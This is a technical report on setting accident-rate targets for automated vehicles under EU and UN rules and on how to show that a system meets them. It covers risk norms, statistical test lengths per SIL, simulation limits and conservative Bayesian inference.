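With the two-out-of-three rule, a single wrong sensor can neither prevent braking nor cause it. But the rule needs three channels that can each detect pedestrians, and at least the camera channel would probably use a neural network. That channel's vote counts as much as each of the others, so the network cannot be QM.

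## Fourth view: set the target for the whole system's accident rate

A fourth group of engineers would start from the harm the whole vehicle may cause. They first decide how often the vehicle may kill or injure someone, then divide that rate among the possible kinds of accident. They use these shares to set limits on braking, steering and perception, and would derive the target for a camera network that votes equally with a lidar and a radar in the same way.

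### Why component levels may be the wrong starting point

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, argue that the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 does not directly suit automated driving. An engineer has to rate each malfunction in each driving situation, and a car that drives itself may meet too many situations to list. The car's decisions also affect the ratings. If it slows beside parked cars, a late detection there does less harm, so the severity rating depends on the design that the rating is supposed to guide.

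ASILs also don't add up to a known risk. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 26262 states neither the acceptable risk behind the levels nor how much risk reduction each one requires. The number of hazards doesn't affect the rating either. Suppose every ASIL D hazard occurred at most once in 100 million hours. A car with five such hazards could have one dangerous event every 20 million hours, and a car with 100 could have one every million hours, even though both met all their goals.

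Khlaaf, working from software safety, reaches a similar position because a system can do harm even when every component works as intended. For example, a car might get into the correct lane for a turn, as required, by forcing the driver behind to brake hard. Khlaaf would add a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this makes another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. She recommends assessing risk for the whole system within a defined set of operating conditions, which the car industry calls an operational design domain.

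### Choosing the rate

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles such as shuttles, trucks on fixed routes and cars that park themselves. It defines risk as unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art.

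The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026. A footnote to the original text gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on EU accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars. At that rate, a million cars each driving an hour a day would cause about 37 deaths a year. The boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 for functions in continuous use is also 10⁻⁷ per hour, but it is a rate of dangerous failures. Most dangerous failures kill nobody, so the same limit applied to deaths allows many more failures.

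The choice of unit also matters, because a target set per hour allows slower vehicles more deaths per kilometre. At one death in ten million hours, a shuttle averaging 20 km/h may cause one death in 200 million kilometres, while a truck averaging 100 km/h may cause one in a billion. The Commission's non-binding guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), stresses that the footnote is only an example. Manufacturers may instead count deaths per kilometre or per trip, injuries, collisions, or the energy of impacts.

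In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards also chose a human comparison, approving global rules that require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules consist of a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it, and a parallel non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. The regulation is not yet in force. A notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

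Requiring an automated car to match a "competent" driver rather than an average one makes the target much stricter. Suppose human drivers cause one death per ten million hours, and drunk, tired or reckless drivers account for half the deaths but only 5% of the driving. The other drivers then cause one death per 19 million hours, so an automated car that matched the overall average would be almost twice as dangerous as those drivers.

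A regulator or manufacturer could also require the system to be safer than humans by a stated factor. Ciuffo and colleagues name no factor, but they suggest a more ambitious threshold where the accident data are poor. They also let manufacturers account for the public's low tolerance of crashes by automated vehicles, and recommend tightening the criteria over time. A factor of ten would tighten the EU's indicative figure to one death in 100 million hours, but it would also bar a system five times as safe as human drivers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) describes public acceptance as a balance between values such as physical wellbeing and mobility, and a death rate measures only part of that balance.

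An absolute target avoids the comparison with human accident rates. Aviation has long used one, limiting catastrophic failure conditions to one in a billion hours. Railway authorities do the same when they set a tolerable hazard rate. The EU's footnote falls in between, because its absolute number comes from human accident records.

### Dividing the target with a quantitative risk norm

Warg and colleagues' quantitative risk norm sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as minor injury, serious injury and death. Engineers then define incident types, such as hitting a pedestrian within a certain speed range, and give each type a share of the maximum frequency for every class it can lead to. The resulting limits on the incident types become the car's safety goals.

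The table works through the class for deaths with invented numbers. The norm allows 100 fatal incidents in a billion hours, which is close to the EU's indicative figure. To find how often an incident of each type may happen, engineers divide its share of the budget by the proportion of such incidents that kill someone:

permitted frequency = share of the budget ÷ proportion that are fatal

| Incident type | Share of the budget, per billion hours | Proportion fatal | Permitted frequency |
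|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits a pedestrian or cyclist at under 30 km/h | 10 | 2% | One in 2 million hours |
| Car hits a pedestrian or cyclist at 30 km/h or more | 40 | 20% | One in 5 million hours |
| Car collides with another vehicle | 30 | 0.3% | One in 100,000 hours |
| Car leaves the road or hits a fixed object | 10 | 2% | One in 2 million hours |
| Any other incident | 10 | 10% | One in 10 million hours |

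Each incident type has to stay within its share of every class's budget. Suppose the limit for slow collisions with pedestrians and cyclists is 50 serious injuries per billion hours, and one in five of these collisions causes a serious injury. The collisions may then happen at most 250 times per billion hours, or once in 4 million hours. This is half the frequency that the deaths budget allows, so the serious-injury limit applies. The collisions will use only half of their share of the deaths budget, and engineers could give the rest to another incident type.

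Warg and colleagues consider a main advantage of this approach to be that engineers can show the set of safety goals is complete. Every collision involves some object at some speed, so it falls into one of the types even if nobody foresaw its cause. Engineers cannot show that a list of malfunctions in driving situations is complete in this way. However, they cannot use the norm to determine how often unforeseen causes will occur, and an estimate that leaves those causes out will be too low.

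### From an incident type to the car's behaviour

A limit per hour becomes a limit per encounter once engineers know how often the car meets the situation. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) does this for pedestrians, with separate norms for different impact speeds because speed largely determines the injury:

permitted probability of impact = average time between encounters ÷ permitted average time between accidents

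The limit in the table is one fast collision in 5 million hours. If a pedestrian steps in front of the car once in 500 hours of city driving, the car may hit at most one in 10,000 of those pedestrians at 30 km/h or more. On a motorway, where this might happen once in 50,000 hours, the limit is one in 100. If the car falls short at 70 km/h, developers can keep improving and simulating it until it is good enough, as the paper suggests. They could also make it drive more slowly in cities, which would help meet the target without changing the pedestrian detector.

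Werling and colleagues similarly divide the acceptable risk among scenarios for driving in motorway traffic jams. They estimate that the hazardous scenario of a tree falling in front of the car occurs about six times in a billion hours. They accept this risk, so the scenario needs neither a safety requirement nor an ASIL. In another scenario, where a vehicle intrudes into the lane, a car that never reacted would cause injuries of the severity in question about once in 500 hours, which is far too often. If that scenario's share of the risk were one such injury in 50 million hours (an invented figure), the car could fail to react in only one of every 100,000 intrusions.

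Engineers can continue the division down to individual components. For example, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) derives limits on a detector's dangerous error patterns from vehicle-level hazards.

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, distinguishes acceptance criteria from validation targets. An acceptance criterion represents the absence of unreasonable risk, such as no more than one fast collision with a pedestrian in 5 million hours. A validation target is a value used to argue that the car meets the criterion, such as a number of test hours without a collision. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, find these terms ambiguous. The standard defines risk through harm to people, but also applies acceptance criteria to hazards and to hazardous behaviour. A limit on injuries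 and a limit on late braking can differ by several orders of magnitude, so engineers have to specify which limit they mean before they divide it.

The shares also have to fit the way failures combine. Ciuffo and colleagues allow manufacturers to split a criterion into parts and validate each separately if an accident requires several independent weaknesses to occur at once. They warn against adding up the remaining risks to judge whether the total is acceptable, because these risks tend to arise in rare and unusual conditions. In a risk norm, adding up the shares is valid as long as the incident types don't overlap, but the total is still uncertain if the frequencies are poorly known.

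### Problems with the human baseline

Human accident rates depend on the road, the vehicle and the service. *Accident data for safety validation* (2022), from the French transport ministry's DGITM, calculates reference rates for automated transport from national accident records and lists urban public transport outside the Paris region separately. The European Transport Safety Council objected that a draft of the EU rule did not require recent data from the area and service concerned. Under that draft, a manufacturer could have judged automated parking against decades-old national figures for whole vehicle categories, which could have made parking more dangerous than it is now.

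Under-reporting also distorts the comparison. If the police record only half of all minor collisions, a driverless car that logs every one would have to be twice as safe as a human driver to match the official figure. Statistics on deaths are usually more complete, but Ciuffo and colleagues warn that people involved in fatal accidents do not represent the average careful driver.

They propose comparing each vehicle with similar ones: a robotaxi with taxis, a shuttle with buses, and an automated truck with other trucks. If no comparable data exist, the manufacturer can rely on expert judgement or argue for the vehicle's safety in another way. This fallback is reasonable, but it weakens the fourth view's main attraction, that the target comes from measured harm.

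### Groups hidden by the average

The overall death rate can fall while one group becomes less safe. Suppose human drivers kill 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians in a billion hours, and an automated fleet kills 20 occupants and 60 pedestrians in the same time. The total falls from 100 to 80, but twice as many pedestrians die. The EU definition of unreasonable risk concerns the overall risk to occupants and other road users, so it alone would not rule out such a fleet.

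A risk norm can prevent this particular exchange by giving pedestrians their own budget. The EU regulation also sets requirements for specific situations. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at no more than 5 km/h.

Smaller groups are harder to protect. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the pedestrians a car meets, a detector that misses them ten times as often as other people raises the average miss rate by only 9%. Wheelchair users would need a budget of their own, and the smaller the group, the longer it takes to collect enough encounters to check whether the budget is met.

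### Finding the part that must improve

An accident target does not identify why a car exceeds it. The car may have a poor detector, a planner that follows too closely, or weak brakes. The target also does not determine how to divide the allowed accident rate among these parts, since a better planner can make up for a worse detector. Engineers who take the first view face the same choice when they divide a failure budget between hardware and a network, but they have fewer parts to consider.

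Dividing the target by scenario helps with this. Ciuffo and colleagues note that the approval authority can use the estimates to see which scenarios carry the most risk and need further measures. If fast collisions with pedestrians take up most of the allowed accident rate, for example, developers can examine how the car detects and responds to pedestrians. They still need a causal analysis to choose among a new camera, more training data and a lower speed.

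### Using a safety case alongside the number

Road testing alone is unlikely to show that a car meets its target. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that highly automated cars would need an infeasible amount of test driving if engineers derived the target for overall risk as they do for driver-assistance systems. Regulators therefore also ask for a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend combining probabilistic results with qualitative arguments.

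For the pedestrian limit in the table, the claim would be that fast collisions happen less than once in 5 million hours. The argument would be that the collision rate is the rate of encounters multiplied by the probability of an impact, and the evidence might be traffic recordings, simulations and track tests. An assessor could object that the recordings came from a quieter city, an error that would not be visible from a single accident rate.

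The UN rules rely heavily on this approach. A session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, says the rules depend more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Proposed guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no method would count as better than another.

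This flexibility suits vehicles as different as a shuttle and a motorway truck, but it also means two robotaxis could be approved under the same rule after being compared with quite different hypothetical drivers. Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles after approval and report significant safety events, so crash records from driverless fleets can later show whether the original estimates were too optimistic.

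## Can testing demonstrate the required failure rates?

Failure budgets and accident targets are only useful if somebody can check that a system meets them. The most direct check is to run the system and count its failures. How long this takes depends mainly on how rare the failures must be.

### How many failure-free hours a level needs

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of r per hour, and its failures are independent of one another. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

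P(no failure in t hours) = exp(−r × t)

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below r per hour, testers need a run long enough that a system with a rate of r or worse would have at most a 5% chance of completing it without failure. At a constant rate r, the chance of running for t hours without failure is e^(−rt). This equals 0.05 when r × t is about 3, so the run has to last about 3/r hours. At 99% confidence it has to last about 4.6/r hours. For a function that acts on demand, r is the probability of failure per demand, and the same formulas give the number of demands.

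The table applies these formulas to the least strict rate in each SIL band, as Ladkin (2015) does in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. The table also shows how long 100 units would need if they ran day and night on different inputs.

| Level | Hours without failure (95%) | Hours without failure (99%) | Time for 100 units (95%) | Demands without failure (95%) | Demands without failure (99%) |
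|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 4 months | 30 | 46 |
| SIL 2 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 3.4 years | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 3 | 30 million | 46 million | 34 years | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 4 | 300 million | 460 million | 340 years | 30,000 | 46,000 |

Other published figures differ from the table's because each band has a strict edge and a lax edge. Braband and Schäbe ask for 3 million failure-free hours at SIL 1, ten times the table's figure, which fits the strict edge of one failure in a million hours. At SIL 4 they ask for 300 million hours, the same as the table, which fits the lax edge of one failure in 100 million hours. The strict edge of SIL 4 would require 3 billion hours.

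According to Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, IEC 61508 uses the strict edge in its guidance on operating experience, so the figure for SIL 2 is 30 million hours. The choice could simply be caution, but it would also make sense if the tested component may use only a tenth of the function's failure budget. A learned component with half the budget, as in Braband and Schäbe's worked example, would need twice the hours in the table.

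The car standard ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence when the evidence is records of past operation, which reduces the failure-free hours needed from 3/r to 1.2/r. For a rate of one failure in ten million hours, that means 12 million hours instead of 30 million. But a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit would then pass 30% of the time.

A single failure during the test increases the required test time. The probability of at most one failure in t hours is exp(−r × t) × (1 + r × t), which falls to 0.05 when r × t is about 4.7. A SIL 3 test that allowed for one failure would therefore need 47 million hours instead of 30 million. If the developers correct the system after the failure, the count should start again, because the corrected system is a different one.

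A system that meets the limit can still easily fail the test. One that is twice as reliable as the limit requires has a 22% chance of running for 3/r hours without a failure, and one that is ten times as reliable has a 74% chance. Developers who plan such a test therefore need a system whose failure rate is well below the upper limit of its band.

Ladkin adds strict conditions. The test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in later use, testers must notice every failure, and the chance of failing must not depend on what happened earlier in the run. He describes a program whose developer assured the assessors that it didn't depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. No amount of testing with a good signal would have revealed this dependence.

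### Why the strictest rates are out of reach

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a 10-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testing a single unit until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average.

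Adding test units shortens the wait in proportion. Ten units would take about 114,000 years and 10,000 units about 114 years. Butler and Finelli had expensive fault-tolerant computers in mind, and thought developers could rarely afford more than ten. Copies of a neural network cost much less, and a million of them would cut the wait to a little over a year. But each copy would need different inputs, because running a million copies on the same recorded drive amounts to one test.

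Reliability growth models fit a curve to a program's falling failure rate as developers remove bugs, then extend the curve to predict the rate after the latest correction. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 corrections.

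The later bugs are hard to find because each would cause failures so rarely. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear, and the last bug in each of the other five programs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The model therefore reduces the testing needed by far too little, even if we generously assume that its curve holds at failure rates nobody has observed.

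There are good reasons to doubt that assumption. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives test data from a command and control system in which nearly twelve times as much testing produced less than a fourfold increase in the mean time to failure. Testing tends to reveal the most troublesome faults first, so later faults take longer to find and correcting them helps less. In a large set of IBM problem reports, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

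The last correction may also have introduced a new fault, and the earlier record doesn't limit how bad that fault could be. As a precaution, Littlewood recommends treating a corrected program as new and counting only the failure-free period since the last change. This is even more appropriate for a learned component, because retraining can alter any of its parameters. A developer who retrains a network every three months can never accumulate more than three months of evidence for one version.

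### What other evidence can add

In 1993 Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked whether other evidence could make up for the missing test hours. They were pessimistic, and Littlewood reached much the same conclusion seven years later. Good development practice is necessary, but there are few data on how reliable the resulting products are. Even with plenty of data, the average reliability of past projects would leave the reliability of the next one uncertain.

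A mathematical proof could in principle show that a program has no faults. But people and proof tools make mistakes, and a wrong proof provides no information about the failure rate. A proof also shows only that the program meets its specification, and a pedestrian detector, unlike the ACAS Xu networks, has no complete specification. Using several different programs also helps, but how much depends on how often they fail together, which is just as hard to measure.

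Littlewood and Strigini also calculated the chance that a system will keep working after a successful test. If the assessor has no other evidence, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of surviving another t hours. A year without failure would thus justify giving even odds of a second such year, but not claiming a rate of one failure in 1,000 years. Assessors who can justify some belief about the system before the test may be able to claim more.

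In practice, experts combine the different kinds of evidence by judgement, as they did for the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The original requirement was a PFD of 0.0001. The experts had evidence from the development process, extensive testing and an analysis of the code, but the tests did not statistically represent real demands and parts of the code were too complex to analyse. They agreed that the evidence supported a PFD of 0.001. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that this weaker figure was enough.

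### How far a car would have to drive

The best-known estimate for automated vehicles comes from *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND. It takes the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and calculates how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe. It does the same for reported injuries and crashes, which are much more common. The table gives the distances in miles and, in brackets, the time 100 cars would take to cover them, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

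| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs in the test | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

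The first row is the 3/r rule applied to miles. The third row needs much more driving because some people will die in a test that long, and testers have to tell a small improvement from chance. The third row assumes 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

These distances are probably underestimates, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known and fixed. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched human drivers at the start of a long test might not match them at the end.

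The fleet of 100 cars, however, is now a modest assumption. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work at the robotaxi company Waymo, compared its crash rates with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*. The 7.1 million miles they studied are more than the first row requires for injuries and crashes, but less than 3% of what it requires for deaths. Larger fleets have since driven much farther. Most of those miles were driven by cars already in service, so they can't support the original decision to release the cars. Outsiders also need to know how far the cars have driven, and Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out that public American crash reports leave this out.

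The EU's indicative figure of one death in ten million hours leads to a similar result. By the 3/r rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death, which would take 100 cars 34 years.

### Why more images may not help

Developers can run a detector on stored images much faster than they can drive a car. Test sets with millions of images might therefore seem to solve the problem. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that no image set can be large enough, because its makers do not choose the images at random. They use a formula from survey statistics for the expected squared error of a measured accuracy:

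expected squared error = ρ² × (N − 1) ÷ n × (1 − n ÷ N) × σ²

Here N is the number of images the system could meet, n is the number in the test set, and σ² measures how much accuracy varies from image to image. The important term is ρ, the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model gets it right. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero. With ρ² at 0.01, Goldman and Tsotsos find that bringing the error down to about 5 percentage points would require a test set containing half of all possible images, or 5 × 10¹⁹ images if 10²⁰ are possible.

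This calculation overstates the number of images needed. A limit in the same paper implies that a small sample from a huge population cannot have such a large ρ. For a billion images out of 10²⁰, ρ² can be at most about 10⁻¹¹, a billionth of the assumed value. A test set much smaller than half the population could therefore be accurate to within 5 points.

The more general conclusion still holds, because a larger test set has the same bias if its makers choose the extra images in the same way. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000 by day and one in 1,000 at night. If 1% of the pedestrians in the test set appear at night, the measured miss rate is about one in 50,000, which is in the SIL 4 band. If 20% of the pedestrians on the road appear at night, the true rate is about one in 4,800, which is only in the SIL 3 band. A test set ten times as large, with the same 1% at night,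 would reduce the random error in the measured rate but not this bias.

If a test set has too few night images, engineers who know how much driving happens at night can correct for this by giving those images more weight, but they cannot do so for a condition that nobody thought to record. Goldman and Tsotsos note that such corrections need reliable information about the whole population, such as a census, and no census of road images exists.

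Even an estimate accurate to within 5 percentage points would be far too coarse for a safety function. SIL 2 permits a PFD of at most 1%, so a small bias in choosing the images could shift the estimate by that much.

### What testing can reach

Functions that act on demand are much easier to test than functions that run all the time, because testers can simulate one demand after another without waiting for real ones. If each demand takes ten minutes, the 3,000 needed for SIL 3 take three weeks. Many protection systems also return to the same starting state after each demand, which makes it reasonable to treat the tests as independent. After Sizewell B was licensed, a team ran a statistical test of its shutdown software on the scale needed for a PFD of 0.0001. Littlewood puts that scale at about 46,000 failure-free demands for 99% confidence.

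Some small programs can go through far more tests than this. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test set-up at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core and checked every answer against a formal specification. At that speed, a 32-core computer could complete the 4.6 million tests needed to demonstrate a failure probability of one in a million in under eight minutes. It could also try every possible input of a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off signals. Camera images have far too many possible values to test exhaustively, and checking a pedestrian detector's answers requires someone to label each image or generate it in a simulator that records where the pedestrians are.

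Testing can also demonstrate low levels for functions that run continuously. A hundred machines could show the SIL 1 rate in about four months if none of them failed, although Thomas argued that testing can't reasonably show even that rate. Testing that many machines seems practical for a warehouse robot, though perhaps not for a one-off chemical plant. With 1,000 machines, SIL 2 would also take about four months, while SIL 4 would take 34 years.

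A car developer can sometimes turn a continuous requirement into a per-demand one. The risk norm in the earlier example limited fast collisions with pedestrians to one in 5 million hours, or one in 10,000 encounters in a city. Showing that the car meets the hourly limit would take 15 million hours of ordinary driving without such a collision. Showing that it meets the limit per encounter would take 30,000 staged encounters without one, or 500 hours at one minute each. The result still depends on the estimate of how often pedestrians step in front of the car, and on how well the staged encounters match real ones.

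Staged encounters don't work for ghost braking, because it occurs when nothing requires the car to brake. A detector might classify a shadow or a poster as a pedestrian at any moment, so the test has to cover the full variety of ordinary driving.

Simulation can provide more hours of driving. A thousand computers, each running ten times faster than real time, would complete the 30 million hours for SIL 3 in about four months. But the failures that matter may come from things the simulator leaves out, such as glare or dirt on the lens. The SMIRK simulator, for example, has one country road, always in clear daylight, so even a billion hours on it would not show how the detector behaves in rain.

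The total failure rate is the rate from causes that the simulator reproduces plus the rate from causes that it doesn't. Simulated hours can show that the first rate is very small, but only real driving or some other argument can put an upper bound on the second. After 300,000 real hours without a failure, causes missing from the simulator could still produce one failure in 100,000 hours. Without further evidence, the system can't claim more than SIL 1, however long the simulation runs.

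Engineers can strengthen the claim by comparing simulator and road results for frequent events, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in a single image at 40 metres. If the miss rates agree across many conditions, the simulator is more believable in those conditions, but the agreement gives no assurance about conditions the comparison left out. Accelerated testing has the same weakness. A hardware engineer can apply extra heat or vibration because the causes of wear are well understood, but Goldman and Tsotsos note that nobody understands the causes of a network's errors well enough to do the equivalent. Kalra and Paddock recommend both methods but expect some uncertainty to remain when cars go on sale.

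To test whether a component meets a particular level, developers would have to freeze one version and run it for the number of demands or hours in the first table, adjusted for its share of the budget. They would also have to draw the inputs at random from the intended use and have someone independent check every answer. Testing a pedestrian detector in a SIL 2 function used on demand could require 300 encounters sampled from a fleet's recordings, or 600 if the detector had half the budget. Each encounter counts once, however many images it contains. Testing for ghost braking at SIL 3 would require at least 30 million hours of varied driving with the same version, or a simulator, if engineers could show that its omissions cause less than one failure in ten million hours.

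## Can prior evidence and Bayesian inference shorten the testing?

The test lengths calculated for each SIL do not account for what the assessor knew before the test began. Assessors usually have some earlier evidence, such as a proof that part of the software is correct, months of simulated operation, or records of similar systems. They can use this evidence through Bayesian inference. They express it as a prior, a probability distribution over the system's possible failure rates, and then update the prior with the test results.

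"Confidence" has different meanings in classical tests and Bayesian assessments. In a classical test, 95% confidence means that a system whose failure rate is above the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. In a Bayesian assessment, it means that the assessor, after seeing the results, assigns a 95% probability to the failure rate being below the limit.

### How a prior can add unjustified confidence

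A prior has to give a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors can justify that much detail. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a shutdown function has a PFD below 0.001, and chooses an exponential curve to fit this belief because the mathematics is easy. The curve also implies that the chance of a PFD above 0.01 is one in ten billion, which all but rules out the bad systems that the test was supposed to catch. The assessor never claimed the chance was that small, and the evidence might be just as compatible with a 5% chance.

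Priors that look neutral have a similar problem. Regulatory guidance suggests the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior. The uniform prior gives a 0.1% probability that the PFD is below 0.001, while the Jeffreys prior gives about 2%. This difference would hardly matter if the data contained many failures, but a safety test should produce few or none, so the choice of prior can determine the result.

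### A worked example of conservative Bayesian inference

Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference in 2011 to avoid these unintended assumptions. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then gives the lowest final confidence that results from any prior that fits those beliefs.

Suppose a shutdown function must have a PFD below 0.001, the upper limit for SIL 3, and the assessor must be 95% confident that it does. The developers aimed for 0.0001, and from the evidence available before the test, the assessor is 90% confident that they achieved it. The assessor also assumes the PFD is at least one in a million, because a valve can jam however good the software is.

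As long as the function never fails in the test, the worst prior that fits these beliefs has just two points:

1. It puts 90% of the probability on a PFD of exactly 0.0001, the worst value that still meets the developers' target.
2. It puts the other 10% just above 0.001, where the function misses the requirement so narrowly that testing is least likely to expose it.
3. A function with a PFD of 0.0001 has a 92% chance of handling 830 demands without a failure. At 0.001 the chance is 44%.
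4. After 830 successes, the confidence that the function meets the requirement is therefore 0.9 × 0.92 ÷ (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44), or 95%.

In general, with θ for the prior confidence, ε for the developers' target, p for the requirement and n for the number of failure-free demands,

confidence = θ × (1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ × (1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ) × (1 − p)ⁿ]

| Prior confidence that the PFD is 0.0001 or better | Failure-free demands needed |
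|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The classical calculation requires about 3,000 demands, so the prior evidence saves testing only if the assessor starts out at least 56% confident. The last row shows the risk of relying on prior confidence, since an assessor who is already 95% confident needs no test at all and the whole claim then rests on an untested judgement.

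The method never supports a PFD better than 0.0001, however long the test runs without a failure. The assessor expressed no belief about values below the target, so the worst prior puts no probability there.

The floor has no effect until something fails. After one failure, the worst prior puts the good system's failure probability at the floor instead of at 0.0001. A failure is almost impossible at the floor, so the observed failure counts heavily against the system, and the assessor needs about 7,660 demands in total, compared with 4,700 in the classical calculation. With a floor of one in 100,000, the total would be about 5,400, so the result depends on the choice of floor, which nobody can measure.

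A prior that is cautious for one claim may be optimistic for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst prior depends on the claim, the observations and the statistical model. An assessor who reuses the worst prior for the average failure rate to support an upper limit can be overconfident.

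### Results for automated vehicles

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) used conservative Bayesian inference to repeat Kalra and Paddock's calculation of how far automated cars must drive without a death to match American drivers. They assumed a company that aims to be 100 times as safe as human drivers, or about one death in 9 billion miles. They set the lowest possible death rate at one in a million billion miles, to allow for tyre and engine failures.

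| Calculation | Miles without a death | Time for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence in the target | 69 million | 3.2 years |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence in the target | 476 million | 22 years |

Strong prior evidence cuts the test distance to a quarter of the classical figure, but weak prior evidence raises it above that figure, because the method gives the assessor's doubts as much weight as their confidence.

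The method also requires more driving than the classical calculation when the claim is close to the company's own target. By the same formula, showing that the cars are 90 times as safe as human drivers would take about 62 billion miles with 90% prior confidence, instead of 25 billion. A car that is 100 times as safe is hard to distinguish from one that is 90 times as safe, and the assessor has no evidence that the cars are safer than the target.

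Deaths during the test sharply increase the distance required. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated the miles needed to support a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death. With 90% prior confidence, the conservative figure is 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. Much of the difference comes from the floor on the death rate. If the floor were one death in a thousand billion miles, the conservative figure would fall to about 2.2 billion.

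All the savings depend on the evidence behind the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. They expect the strongest evidence to come from conventional safety monitors that can stop the car, since engineers can verify these by established methods. Such evidence is harder to get for pedestrian detection, which has no simple monitor. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes an assessor who is 90% confident of a PFD below 0.001, partly because the developers had to meet SIL 3. That is a weak reason, because nobody has shown how much SIL 3 methods reduce failures.

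### A reliability claim holds for one operational profile

These calculations all assume that the test has the same operational profile, or mix of situations, as later use. Suppose a driverless shuttle fails dangerously 50 times in a billion hours of ordinary driving, but once in 10,000 hours of heavy snow. The table shows its overall failure rate for different shares of driving hours spent in heavy snow.

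| Share of hours in heavy snow | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 60 | SIL 3 |
| 0.1% | 150 | SIL 2 |
| 1% | 1,050 | SIL 1 |

A shuttle that runs all year round would encounter less than one hour of heavy snow a year in the first row and about nine hours in the second. Testing would probably not reveal the weakness, because a test of 30 million hours with 0.01% snow contains 3,000 hours of snow, and the shuttle has a 74% chance of getting through those without a failure.

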